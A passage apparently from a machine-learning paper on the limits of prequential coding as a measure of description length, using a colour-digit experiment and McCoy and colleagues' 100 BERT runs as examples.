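Another limit is that prequential coding measures description length only on data built from the training distribution, whereas true Kolmogorov complexity describes a model's outputs on every input. Two models that make the same predictions on that data get the same score, even if they differ on other inputs. This matters little in the colour experiment, because every combination of digit and colour already occurs in training and the shift only changes how often each one occurs. But the theory gives no prediction for a blue digit when all the training digits are red or green.

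Marty and colleagues' description length also cannot be used to choose between runs of the same procedure. They average their estimates over several runs, so the result describes an architecture, a training method and a dataset together. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs shared all three, so they would have the same description length, although their accuracy on swapped sentences ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.
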